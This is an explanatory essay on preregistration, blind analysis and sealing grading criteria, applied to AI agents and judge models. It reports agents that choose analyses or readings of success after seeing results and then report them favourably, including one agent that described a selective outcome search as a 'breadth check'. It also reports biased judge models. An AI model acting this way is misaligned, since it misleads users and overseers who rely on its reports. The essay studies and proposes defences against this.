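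Bak-Coleman and Devezer (2024), in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, compared the paper with the project's records. The project originally set out to test the "decline effect", the idea that merely studying a phenomenon makes it shrink in later studies, and found no support for it. The published paper moved most of those results to a supplement and focused on replicability, using measures and analyses that its authors had not preregistered.

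The researchers also had room to choose how to define replicability. *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023) points out that their reported rate combined repeated attempts at the same effect with attempts at different effects, and asks whether they could have chosen this definition after seeing the data.

The journal retracted the paper in 2024 after an investigation of more than seven months. Its notice cites, among other problems, "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". Jessica Hullman, who reviewed the paper for that investigation, discusses it in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024). She found that "original discoveries" sometimes meant effects from the pilot studies and sometimes those from the later confirmatory studies. She also found preregistrations for only a handful of the pilots, although the paper claimed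 that the pilots were preregistered.

The case is evidence that a claim of preregistration is not a reliable sign of quality. However, the original plan was still on the public record, so critics could show that the question had changed. Without that record, the paper would have looked like an ordinary study of replicability with an impressive result.

### Does a recorded plan make a test good?

Some critics think preregistration addresses the wrong problem even when researchers follow their plans. In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Szollosi and colleagues argue that a statistical test is informative only if the statistical model closely represents the underlying theory, and that fixing the test in advance does little to help if it doesn't.

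Gelman and Loken use the example of a maths test taken by Democrats and Republicans. If researchers preregister a test on men, its false-alarm rate stays at 5%. But a positive result barely supports the theory, because the theory would have fitted an effect found only among women equally well.

Szollosi and colleagues also reject the more modest claim that writing a plan makes people think harder about their theories. Researchers who have tried it tend to disagree. Pick and colleagues cite a survey in which researchers said that preregistration greatly improved their hypotheses, designs and analysis plans, though projects took slightly longer and caused more stress. These opinions don't show that the theories were any better.

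*Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile*, by Nosek and colleagues, makes the narrower case that preregistration helps to separate planned from unplanned research by reducing flexibility that researchers themselves may not notice. This holds whether or not the theory is any good. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published a reply to Szollosi and colleagues that accepts part of their argument, namely that applied behavioural research is only as good as the theories it draws on.

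The disagreement is partly about which weakness does more damage. Lakens (2025), who defends preregistration, quotes Szollosi and colleagues as saying that theories "dictate what comparisons are necessary". If a theory dictated a single comparison, a plan would add little, because researchers would have no choices to exploit, but many choices remain when a theory allows several comparisons. Weak theory is therefore a reason to want a recorded plan and also a reason not to expect too much from it.

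The Psychonomic Society's *Preregistration of a forking path* raises a related objection. It accepts that a plan proves the analysis wasn't chosen to suit the data, but questions whether this makes the finding stronger evidence, other things being equal. The answer probably depends on what readers can see. Readers with all the data and enough time could run every reasonable analysis themselves and ignore the date of the plan. Most readers see only the analysis that the researchers selected, so it helps to know whether the results influenced the selection.

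The theory objection also applies to grading, since a rubric that defines "faster" in advance can still define it wrongly.

### When a departure is justified

A plan can turn out to be impossible or foolish to follow. Brodeur and colleagues give examples from economics, where many participants may drop out of a trial or few may take up the treatment. FORRT, an organisation that publishes guidance on open research, advises researchers to list every departure from the plan, discuss it, and show how it affected the results.

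Suppose the researchers running the blood-pressure trial discover a faulty monitor at one clinic. They can reasonably exclude that clinic, because the fault would justify excluding it whichever side the results favoured. The paper should still report the effect with and without the clinic. It would be unreasonable to switch from blood pressure at 12 weeks to blood pressure at 6 weeks because only the earlier figure improved, since the researchers would not have switched if the 12-week result had been good.

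Disclosing the second change doesn't make it harmless. A reader who knows about it can treat the 6-week result as something to test in another trial, but the original trial still failed on its primary outcome.

### Blind analysis

Predicting every choice is hard in work that develops step by step. In the Psychonomic Society's *Prediction, pre-specification and transparency*, a researcher who builds computational models of learning expresses reservations about preregistration, especially as a way to show what a scientist knew at each stage. Physicists often use blind analysis instead, making their choices while looking at real data but keeping the result hidden from themselves.

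The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, a US particle physics laboratory, measured how quickly the magnetic axes of muons (heavier relatives of electrons) turn in a magnetic field. Calculating the result required the exact frequency of the experiment's clock. Two people outside the team set the clock slightly off its nominal frequency and kept the exact value secret. The analysts could still compare methods and look for errors, but they couldn't tell whether their result agreed with the theoretical prediction. They learned the true frequency in 2021, after settling the analysis.

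In searches for rare particles, physicists can hide the part of the data where a signal would appear. They choose their selection rules using simulations and the surrounding data, then look at the hidden part.

The right method depends on the bias it is meant to prevent. A secret shift works well if researchers might steer towards an expected number, but less well if they want a large effect, because they can still see which analysis gives the largest figure. For a drug trial, a colleague could instead shuffle the labels that show who received the drug. The analyst would still see realistic measurements, including gaps and outliers, but any difference between the groups would be due to chance. Choosing the analysis with the biggest difference would therefore give little or no advantage once the true labels were restored.

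Blind analysis lets researchers respond to surprises that no plan would have anticipated, but it doesn't settle what counts as success, so they also need to decide that before they see the result. Otherwise they could obtain an honest estimate and then interpret it generously, much as Claude Code did in the immigration experiment. If someone finds a mistake after the result is known, the safest course is to report both the original and corrected figures.

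### Specificity, outside checks and disclosure

The evidence that more specific preregistration reduces bias is promising but uneven. Economics papers with a full plan showed fewer signs of bias than those that only registered. But when Brodeur and colleagues rated how specifically each registry entry described its outcomes, they found no clear link between specificity and bias at the 5% significance threshold. When an entry discussed how large a sample the study needed, a significant result was 1.38 times as likely to be published as a non-significant one, compared with 1.77 times when it didn't. Entries that discussed sample size did no better on the threshold test.

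The largest differences are seen with registered reports, in which outside reviewers can enforce the plan. Chambers and Tzavella (2021) conclude that the format seems to be working as intended, though they don't consider it a universal solution. Checking after publication is slow, and journals can easily ignore the results. Goldacre and colleagues needed between one and seven hours to check each trial, and the five journals published only 23 of their 58 correction letters, with two journals rejecting every letter. Brodeur and colleagues suggest giving referees the plan along with the paper, or having journals check compliance as some already check data.

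None of these studies compares how well findings hold up after disclosed and undisclosed departures, so the case for disclosure rests more on logic than on measurement. A reader who knows that an outcome is new can at least discount it. Few authors volunteer that information. In the trials that Goldacre and colleagues audited, the trial authors declared only 13.7% of the outcomes they had added.

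## How can a reading be fixed before the answer is graded?

Graders could be stopped from choosing a convenient reading if, as in preregistration, the task's meaning and the criteria for success were decided before any answer exists. The table sets out one procedure for doing this. Researchers have tested parts of it, but the procedure as a whole is a proposal.

| Step | What happens | Evidence so far |
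|---|---|---|
| 1. List the readings | Write down every reading that a fair-minded person would accept | Proposal |
| 2. Choose one | Ask the person who set the task, or pick a reading and state it | Partly tested, by comparing criteria from people with criteria from models |
| 3. Write the verdict rule | State which results count as success | Proposal, with weak support from AI agents' research plans |
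| 4. Seal the record | Lodge a dated copy that nobody can alter, before any answer exists | Tested for research that uses models to label data |
| 5. Grade without commentary | Give the judge the work, but not the author's account of it | Partly tested, using authorship labels and earlier scores |
| 6. Log every departure | Record what changed, when, why, and who had seen the results | Some researchers do this, but its effect is unknown |

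### A record for the faster program

When asked to "make this program faster", the agent made an edit that cut the mean running time by 12% but raised the longest by 8%. The user could have made the following record before the agent started.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | "Make this program faster", with 20 inputs to time it on |
| Acceptable readings | (a) The mean running time falls. (b) The mean falls by at least 10%. (c) The program is at least 1.25 times as fast on average. (d) The longest running time falls. (e) No input takes longer than before |
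| Questions to the user | Would you accept a faster average if the slowest input got slower? *No, every request has a time limit.* May some inputs get slower if the longest running time falls? *Yes.* |
| Chosen reading | (d) |
| Verdict rule | Success if every output is unchanged and the longest running time falls by at least 5%; otherwise failure. The mean has no effect on the verdict |
| Measurement | Run both versions on the same machine, time each input 11 times and take the median |
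| Attempts | The agent may try any number of edits but submits one |
| Failed runs | A crash counts as a failure. If the machine itself breaks down, repeat all the timings once |
| Grader | A timing script that receives the edited program but not the agent's message |
| Seal | A dated copy, held by a third party before the agent receives the task |
| Departures | None at the time of sealing |

Under this record the edit fails. The agent can still report the 12% improvement, and the user may keep the edit, but it still counts as a failure. The edit to the second program, which raised the mean by 3% and cut the worst case by 15%, would pass under the same rule. The agent would then have one success out of two, whereas an agent that chose its readings after seeing the results could report two.

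Here, two questions were enough to choose among five readings. If the user isn't available, the agent can pick a reading and state it where the user will see it. The agent still needs a rule for turning the result into a verdict, which many of the agents' plans in the immigration experiment lacked. "The longest running time falls" doesn't specify by how much. Timings vary slightly from run to run, so without the 5% threshold an edit could pass by luck.

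A common way to seal a digital file is to publish its hash, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if anyone edits them. The hash proves little if only the file's author has a copy of it, since the author could replace both the file and the hash.

Suppose it turns out that one of the 20 inputs makes the program download a file, so the running time on that input depends mostly on the network. The user could reasonably drop that input for both versions of the program. The log should give the date, the reason, whether anyone had already seen the timings, and the verdict with and without the input. For judge models, the reporting checklist *LLJ Cards* (2026) has users document their criteria, how they validated any new ones, and what the criteria may miss.

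A timing script ignores the agent's message, but a judge model may not. Chae and colleagues found that judges gave identical work a higher score when a label described it as their own. According to *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), earlier scores also compromise a judge's independence. The researchers compared grades for the same answer with and without a random failing score that was presented as a previous judge's. Neither experiment withheld an agent's full account of its work, which may include something the judge needs to know, such as a test that the agent couldn't run.

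### Registering for the next model

Sealing works well in a drug trial because the results don't exist yet. Researchers who use a model to produce or label data can usually get results within minutes. They could try 50 prompts, find one that gives the answer they want, and then register it. The registration date would be genuine, and the plan would look like an honest one. An agent could likewise write and time ten edits before proposing the reading of "faster" that suits the best of them. A developer could try dozens of judge set-ups before registering one.

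*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers settle their procedure on current models and register it, along with a rule for which future models are eligible. They then run the study on the first eligible model that comes out. Nobody can have tuned the procedure to that model, because it didn't exist when they registered.

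Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks that had no real effect to find. In one, a model sorted 100 peer reviews from 2020 into human-written and AI-written, though they presumed that people wrote them all. In the other, a model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and said which day had fewer calories. A researcher promoting a diet programme would want the model to pick the second day, but there was no programme, and the second day had fewer calories only about half the time.

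The researchers ran 11 configurations on 20 models from four companies. The configurations varied the prompt's wording and examples, the randomness of the output, and whether the model saw items singly or in batches of ten. Some prompts were slanted, for instance by describing the diet programme as promising. Any result at least three percentage points above the true value counted as manipulated. (The last two rows of the table come from a count of the published results.)

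| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0% AI-written | 50% lower on the second day |
| Manipulated results | 23 | 44 |
| Manipulated results that did not recur on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| Share of all valid runs that counted as manipulated | 12% | 24% |
| Models on which at least one configuration produced a manipulated result | 12 of 19 | 15 of 18 |

For the food diaries, a researcher who could search all 11 configurations would have found a false effect on 15 of 18 models (83%). A configuration that had produced a false effect on one model did so on the next only 27% of the time, close to the 24% rate for all valid runs, so the earlier search gave almost no advantage. For the peer reviews, manipulated results recurred 26% of the time, about twice the overall rate of 12%, so some of the manipulation carried over.

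The 53% threshold is lenient. With 100 food diaries, a standard one-sided test at the 5% level would require 59%. Only two of the 184 valid runs reached 59%, both with the same model. Most of the manipulated results the protocol blocked were therefore small shifts that a significance test would have rejected anyway.

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice by registering their plan on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven configurations that had produced a false effect on the previous model did not do so on Grok 4.20.

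The protocol still blocked at least 60% of manipulated results when a simulated researcher deliberately registered the configuration that had the largest effect or had worked most often. Within a single company's models, it blocked at least 50%, though some of these groups were small. When the researchers added real effects to the diary data, testing the next model detected them about as often as retesting the same one.

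The main drawback is having to wait for the next model. Someone who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of ten days. A dishonest researcher could also register many plans and report only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues note that registries have some defences against this, such as blocking near-duplicate plans or making every plan public after a delay.

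The method is less suited to choosing a reading. A new model helps if the registered choice depends on a quirk of the old one, but a loose criterion may be equally loose for every judge. If the user chooses the reading based on the mean because an existing edit passes it, the next judge will pass the edit too. The answers must therefore also be new. The user could lock the record and have the agent start again, or time the program on inputs the agent has never seen. Thomas and colleagues did not test this use of the protocol.

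### Criteria and answers written in advance

A judge model can also commit itself before it sees an answer, by writing either its criteria or its own solution.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested criteria written in advance on 1,147 pairs of answers. Human experts wrote a short list of yes-or-no criteria for each task, using only the instruction. Seven judge models then picked the better answer in each pair under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric the judge wrote from the instruction, and with the experts' rubric.

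Writing a rubric first improved every judge's accuracy, but six of the seven gained only 2 to 7 percentage points, while DeepSeek-v3.2 gained 19 from a very low start. The experts' rubrics added another 22 to 28 points. GPT-5.1, for example, scored 51.5% without a rubric, 54.6% with its own and 82.9% with the experts'. Zhang and colleagues had selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better presented, so the gains would probably be smaller on ordinary tasks.

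Both kinds of rubric were written before the judge saw the answers, so timing can't explain the difference between them. In one task, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The experts' rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate. The model settled on the wrong reading in advance and wrote a rubric that checks the arithmetic, so an answer that assumes 3% passes and one that asks for the rate fails.

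More computation did little to help. When GPT-4o-mini used 32 sampled rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) reports a case study in which meeting all of a model's criteria often failed to raise an answer's score on an expert's rubric. RubricBench has no condition in which criteria are written after seeing the answers, so none of this tests whether writing them in advance works better.

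In Zhou's experiments on school maths, false passes fell sharply when the judge wrote its own solution first. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, looked for this method in eight popular packages for evaluating models and found that none of the 24 relevant default configurations used it. Nine had the judge work through the problem with the answer already in view, which Zhou had found helped little.

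Gozel then ran an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote batches of short programs and Claude Opus 4.8 judged them. The two highest-scoring programs in each batch became the starting point for the next. Half of each program's score came from the judge and half from tests used in selection. Hidden tests, not used in selection, checked which programs were correct. The table gives the number of faulty programs that scored at least 0.8 out of 1, in two runs of 96 programs each.

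| Task | Judge sees the program straight away | Judge writes its own solution first | Judge's own solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping or touching intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 | Correct |
| Parse written durations | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 | Wrong |

The bug in the first task can almost be defended as a generous reading of the task. The faulty programs merged the interval from 1 to 2 with the interval from 3 to 4. The judge identified the line responsible and praised it for correctly handling "touching" intervals. The judge's mistake is understandable because no whole number lies between 2 and 3, but the intervals don't touch.

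In the second task, the judge's own solution accepted badly formed durations, and programs with the same fault got high scores. Committing to a solution therefore makes the judge about as reliable as its own answer. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across 11 models. When judges used their own answers as references, the correlation between how well they answered and how well they judged rose by 0.35 on average.

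Gozel suggests first checking whether the judge can solve the task. Opus solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, so its perfect record there may have been partly luck. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it every time. Even when Haiku judged without writing a solution first, only 4 of the 96 programs in its run were faulty and still scored at least 0.8.

### Formal statements

The strictest way to fix a reading is to write the task in a formal language. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is a benchmark of 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026. Each is stated in Lean, and an AI system must prove the statement or its negation. A checking program accepts a proof only if the statement it proves, along with every definition that statement depends on, exactly matches the trusted copy. A system therefore can't succeed by proving an easier theorem or changing what a word means.

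A person still has to choose the statement. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper on the benchmark, that some of Erdős's problems contained several possible questions. Bloom chose the one that best captured the "spirit" of the problem, which was usually the hardest. The hardest reading may be wrong, but it is a sensible default when the person who set the task can't be asked, because it leaves little room to make the task easier through interpretation.

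The choice of reading can change the answer, as it does for Erdős-741, a problem outside the benchmark. The problem asks about the density of a set, which is roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to it. If that share never approaches a single value, mathematicians can use its highest long-run value (the upper density) or its lowest (the lower density). An AI agent proved the statement for upper density and disproved it for exact density. The lower-density version remains open, but Bloom's website now marks the problem as solved.

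Adamczewski and Bloom's verdict rule allowed one attempt and $300 of computation per problem. OpenAI hadn't yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so they calculated costs using an older model's prices, which turned out to be about half the real ones. At the real prices, the model's disproof of Erdős's first problem had cost $405. They left it out of the official score, which fell from three solved problems to two, and reported it separately. They also disclosed that the model had been shown the wrong budget figures while it worked, which may have affected how it paced its work.

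A strict rule can also exclude valuable work. The benchmark gives no credit for a proof that a conjecture implies some famous open problem, though mathematicians might consider that result conclusive. It also gives no credit for a correct argument that the model can't express in Lean. Even with strict statements, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI.

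Exact wording can still be wrong. If someone had translated the misprinted version of Erdős-75 into Lean, the checker would have accepted a proof of the wrong statement.

### When people need to see answers first

Criteria drift is the strongest objection to fixing a reading in advance. People often can't say what they want until they see some answers, so a reading fixed early may preserve a standard they would soon reject.

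Shankar and colleagues found that five of their nine practitioners added or reinterpreted criteria as they graded. They describe a catch-22 in which participants needed criteria to grade outputs but had to grade outputs to find their criteria. One participant thought the software should make everyone look at 20 examples first. Another twice failed an output that seemed acceptable, just to stay consistent with earlier grades. A sealed rubric would force graders to put consistency ahead of their own judgment every time.

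More time might not solve the problem. Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria never fully settle, because people adapt them to whatever the model produces, and a new model will make new kinds of mistakes. Training methods that revise rubrics also rely on seeing answers. In *EvoRubric* (2026), a model can add up to ten criteria after reading the answers.

When someone changes a criterion, it is hard to tell whether they have discovered what they wanted or just got used to what the model does. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises this question about people and models, following a study in which both set criteria before and after seeing outputs.

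One solution is to develop the criteria on some outputs and grade others. A practitioner with 100 tweets could look at the model's output for 20, relax the proper-noun rule from "all" to "most", fix the revised rule, and then grade the other 80. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) revises rubrics in a similar way. A model proposes new wording for a criterion that bad answers can exploit, and the researchers accept it only if it reduces exploitation on a separate development set without making judges disagree much more. After the revisions, exploiting answers received high scores 36.0% of the time, down from 46.4%, with little change in agreement between judges.

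The split has several costs:

- Fewer outputs are left to grade. With a true pass rate of 20%, the standard deviation of the measured rate rises from 4.0 points with 100 outputs to 4.5 with 80.
- A new kind of failure may appear among the 80. The practitioner can log it and change the rule for the next batch, but the current verdicts have to follow the sealed rule, even where it now looks wrong.
- The two sets must be properly separate. If several outputs concern the same news story, they should all go into the same set.
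- A single task, such as speeding up one program, has no other outputs to learn from. The user would have to look at answers to similar tasks, or discard a trial answer and ask for a new one.

The split also can't show whether relaxing the rule was a good idea. It stops the practitioner from fitting the rule to the 80 outputs, but "most" is easier to satisfy than "all" in both sets. If the task's purpose required every entity to be a proper noun, the pass rate would still be too high.

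### A sealed test of clearer rubrics

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, combined a split with a sealed plan to test whether models could clarify a rubric without asking people what they meant. Disagreement between judge models may reveal which parts of the rubric are ambiguous. If so, another model could rewrite those parts.

They divided the rubrics of three benchmarks (news summaries, medical conversations and chat) into 75 clauses. Five judges from three companies graded a development set of 20% of the articles and conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the clauses that had caused the most disagreement. For comparison, it also rewrote an equal number of other clauses. The judges graded the remaining 80% with the original rubric, both rewritten versions and three other variants, in almost 130,000 requests.

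Before this final grading, Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and tests and sealed the rubrics, judge settings and sample with a hash. They extracted the human ratings for the final set only afterwards. They registered the plan themselves, not with an outside registry, so readers have to trust them about its date. Their log lists nine changes with dates and reasons. One relaxed a preliminary check after a judge failed it, and the researchers rechecked 67 earlier checks against the new rule to confirm that it would not have changed any other result.

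On the news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement between the judges by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092). Rewriting other clauses made almost no difference. But the judges' agreement with human experts did not detectably change (estimated change −0.007, interval −0.037 to 0.021).

In the chat results, agreement between judges rose by 0.027, and the interval excluded zero. Han and Kim reported no effect because their verdict rule, set beforehand, required a rise of at least 0.05. A researcher who chose the standard afterwards could have called the same result a success. Han and Kim found no effect on the medical conversations either, though the rewritten clauses applied to only 15% of the graded items there.

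The likely explanation is that the model resolved each ambiguity without knowing which reading the human raters had used, so the judges could agree on a reading that the raters didn't share. In a planned secondary comparison, agreement with people was slightly lower on all three benchmarks after rewriting the disputed clauses than after rewriting the others, but the interval for every difference included zero.

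The study can't rule out a small improvement in agreement with people. Three of the five judges were Claude models, like the model that rewrote the rubrics, so they may have been especially likely to interpret the new wording in the same way. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement between judges to find ambiguous clauses, then using the original instructions or a small set of human ratings to decide what those clauses should mean.

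## What can be done if the reading was not fixed in advance?

Most tasks come without a definition of success that was fixed in advance. An evaluator who has only the task, the answer and a favourable report can still grade the answer under every acceptable reading. If the agent or judge is still available, the evaluator can also run it again on different results and see whether its choices change.

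### Reporting every reading

Multiverse analysis is the statistical counterpart of grading under every reading. Researchers list the defensible options for each choice, run every combination, and report the distribution of results. A study with three ways to exclude outliers, two outcome measures and four sets of control variables has 24 analyses. A specification curve plots the 24 estimates in order of size above a grid that marks the options behind each one. A reader can see whether, say, every positive estimate comes from the same outcome measure.

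For the edit that cut a program's mean running time by 12% and raised the longest by 8%, the multiverse is the five readings of "faster". The edit passes two and fails three. Reporting that result is more informative than reporting "success", but it doesn't mean the user has a 40% chance of being satisfied. If someone added the reading "the mean falls by at least 5%", the same edit would pass three of six.

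*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) cites a warning that a multiverse can become an analytic "black hole" if nobody justifies the alternatives in it. A list of readings has the same weakness. So does Pan and colleagues' rule that a verdict must hold under every permitted weighting, because one far-fetched weighting can block a sensible verdict.

### Eight set-ups for one judge

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, ran a small multiverse analysis of a judge model on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which the judge compares two models' answers to difficult coding and mathematics prompts. GPT-4.1 judged the same pairs of answers to 500 prompts under eight sets of instructions. These combined two sets of criteria (the benchmark's own, or a version that puts accuracy first), two output formats (reasoning then a verdict, or the verdict alone), and the presence or absence of a sentence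 describing the task as coding assistance.

Yorke also ran every set-up at least twice without changing anything, which few such studies do. Rerunning the default set-up moved the overall score by about one point out of 100, but changed the result (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of prompts. These changes mostly cancelled out, with 56 prompts moving towards one model and 49 towards the other between the first two runs.

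To isolate the effect of new instructions, Yorke took the share of prompts whose outcome changed and subtracted the average share that changed when each of the two set-ups was rerun. For example, when the judge gave only a verdict, 41.6% of outcomes differed from the default. Reruns changed 21.2% of outcomes under the default set-up and 5.6% under the verdict-only one, an average of 13.4%, so the excess is $41.6 - 13.4 = 28.2$ points.

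| Change to the default instructions | Change in overall score | Prompts with a different outcome | Excess over reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the task as coding assistance | +0.5 | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
| Put accuracy first | −0.5 | 26.9% | 6.7 points |
| Give the verdict without reasoning | −4.1 | 41.6% | 28.2 points |

The verdict-only instructions mainly increased ties, from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts. These instructions also left out several others, so the missing reasoning may not explain the whole effect.

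A developer who chose one set-up late for the whole benchmark could move the result by about 4.5 points, since average scores for the eight set-ups ranged from 49.4 to 53.9. Choosing separately for each prompt would allow a much larger change, because only 131 of 496 prompts (26.4%) had the same outcome in all 17 runs. Much of that variation, though, comes from noise rather than different interpretations of the criteria.

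These rates are probably higher than is typical for a judge, because Yorke chose two closely matched models and outcomes changed most often where the judge had little or no preference. The study also has almost no correct answers to compare the verdicts with, so it can't show which set-up is best. Yorke recommends choosing a few alternative set-ups in advance, repeating each one, and reporting changes in individual verdicts along with the overall score.

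### Opposing conclusions that pass review

AI agents can now easily generate a multiverse, which takes a lot of work to write out by hand. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state and whether coffee affects health. For each question, 20 agents received a paragraph stating one belief and 20 received a paragraph stating the opposite. All 40 had the same data and the same instruction to analyse it rigorously. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 as its finding.

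On all four questions, the two groups' results differed in line with their assigned beliefs. On immigration, the gap between the groups' average estimates was 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real relationship, a smaller gap remained.

The groups' results were nearly identical at first but diverged over the ten rounds. For instance, two agents found essentially the same negative estimate, but the one with anti-immigration views recorded it as a consistent effect, while the one with pro-immigration views attributed it to differences between countries and planned another model. The final choice of what to report widened the gap further.

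Most analyses passed review. Reviewers judged from a structured summary whether each analysis contained an error serious enough that nobody should trust the estimate. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86%). In a sample of 40, a majority of three human experts passed 31 (78%). The experts often disagreed with one another, so a pass is weak evidence that an analysis is sound. As with Bertran and colleagues' auditor, even a perfect reviewer can't see the 99 models that a report leaves out.

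The effect of the beliefs seems to depend on the model. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, repeated the immigration experiment and got similar results with Sonnet 4.6. But with two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, no agent with a pro- or anti-immigration persona reported a significant result that matched its persona.

### The m-value

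Miao and colleagues propose a number for how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could reasonably have run. Let $t_0$ be the reported result, and let $T(A)$ be the result of a plausible analysis $A$ on the same data. If $A$ is drawn at random from a collection of plausible analyses, the m-value is

$$m = 2\min\{\Pr[T(A) \le t_0],\ \Pr[T(A) \ge t_0]\}.$$

The m-value measures how often another analysis of the same data would give a result this extreme, whereas a p-value measures how often the same analysis would do so with other data. The factor of two covers extreme results in either direction.

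Suppose agents produce 100 plausible analyses, and two of them give an estimate at least as high as the reported one. The m-value is $2 \times 0.02 = 0.04$, so the reported analysis is unusual. Now suppose someone adds 20 analyses by agents with a strong belief in the effect, and eight of these also reach the reported estimate. That makes 10 out of 120, and the m-value rises to 0.17. The reported analysis now looks much more typical, although neither it nor the data has changed.

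The main objection to the m-value, pressed by Gunsilius and colleagues, is that it depends on which analyses are in the collection, and therefore on the agents, prompts and personas that produced them. Miao and colleagues accept that an m-value is meaningful only relative to a stated collection. They also rebuilt their immigration collection with a different company's agent, and for 93% of human analyses the m-value stayed on the same side of 0.05. This eases the concern about the choice of agent more than the concern about the choice of personas.

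Their immigration collection contains 4,392 analyses that passed AI review. About 71% of the estimates are negative, and the middle 95% of the test statistics run from −5.3 to 2.9, a range that includes strong evidence of a negative effect and significant evidence of a positive one. Measured against this collection, 13.5% of 897 analyses by human teams had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had drawn their analyses from it at random. The excess could come from selective reporting or from methods the agents didn't try, since about a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never used.

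An unusual analysis can also be the right one. If a user cares only about the slowest request, most people's readings of "faster" may be irrelevant, and a low m-value would count against the one reading that matters.

### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues instead measure how strongly an agent's choice of analysis depends on the results. They simulated 100 trials of an employment programme, each with 2,000 participants. The programme had no effect on any of the nine outcomes, measured after 6 and 12 months. They prompted the agent for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let it choose the outcome, the participants to include and the details of the statistical model.

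The agents reported a significant result far more often than the 5% expected from a single test fixed in advance:

| Agent | Significant results where no effect exists | Independent 5% tests that would produce this rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 26 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 41 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 76 |

(The last column uses the independence formula, $1-0.95^k$.) The individual analyses were sound, since only 4% to 6% of the results were significant when the researchers ran GPT-6-Luna's programs on fresh data with no effect. The remaining false positives came from choosing an analysis after seeing the data.

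Their correction works as follows:

1. The agent analyses the full data set and reports an analysis with p-value $u$.
2. The researchers draw many random subsamples of the data and run the agent's original code on each one. They call a subsample favourable if its p-value is $u$ or lower.
3. A fresh copy of the agent receives the original prompt and one subsample. It picks an analysis, then compares it with the original and reports whether the two match. Let $a_1$ be the share of matches on favourable subsamples and $a_0$ the share on the others.
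4. The corrected p-value is

$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{u\,a_1}{u\,a_1+(1-u)\,a_0}.$$

The formula follows from the definition of a p-value. If there is no effect, the p-value is $u$ or lower with probability $u$. The numerator is therefore the chance that both the data look this favourable and the agent picks the analysis, and the denominator is the chance that it picks the analysis at all. If the agent picks it equally often whether or not the data look this favourable, $a_1 = a_0$ and the p-value stays the same.

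In one test, a researcher at an imaginary pro-immigration think tank asked GPT-6-Luna for its "most compelling finding" on immigration and welfare. The agent tried six outcomes and reported that immigration reduces support for helping the unemployed, with $p = 0.0123$. Its log described trying the other outcomes as a "breadth check", but it then chose this one for having "the clearest negative estimate". Fresh copies made the same choice on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 others, so

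$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{0.0123 \times 0.158}{0.0123 \times 0.158 + 0.9877 \times 0.064} \approx 0.030.$$

The agent was about 2.4 times as likely as usual to choose this analysis when it looked favourable, but the result is still significant after the correction. Its m-value was an unremarkable 0.23. The m-value measures how unusual the result is rather than how strongly the agent selected for it, so an agent can select heavily and still end up with a typical result.

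In the simulations, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's false-positive rate from 98% to 5.1%. On data from three real studies in which the researchers had made sure that the treatment had no effect, the rate fell from 97% to 5.9%. However, the correction misses some real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test chosen in advance detected an effect 79% of the time, while the corrected test did so 49% of the time. For a rise of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%.

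The method needs an agent that accurately reports which analysis it ran, and whose choices depend on the results about as strongly in small samples as in the full data. Fresh copies of the agent must also pick the original analysis often enough to measure. In 19 of 99 simulated trials, none did, so the researchers had to treat the result as not significant. The correction covers only the agent's choices, so if a person rewrites the prompt after each disappointing answer, replaying the final prompt won't detect that added selection.

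### Why the agents' own corrections failed

Some agents tried to correct for the problem. The usual method is to count the tests and require stronger evidence as the count rises. In the simulated trials, GPT-6.1-Sol and both Claude models did this for nearly all of their significant findings, and GPT-6-Luna did it for 58%.

This works only if the list of tests is fixed before anyone sees the data and includes everything the agent might have reported. The agents counted only the tests they ran, which leaves out the tests they would have run if the data had looked different. Gelman and Loken made the same argument about human researchers.

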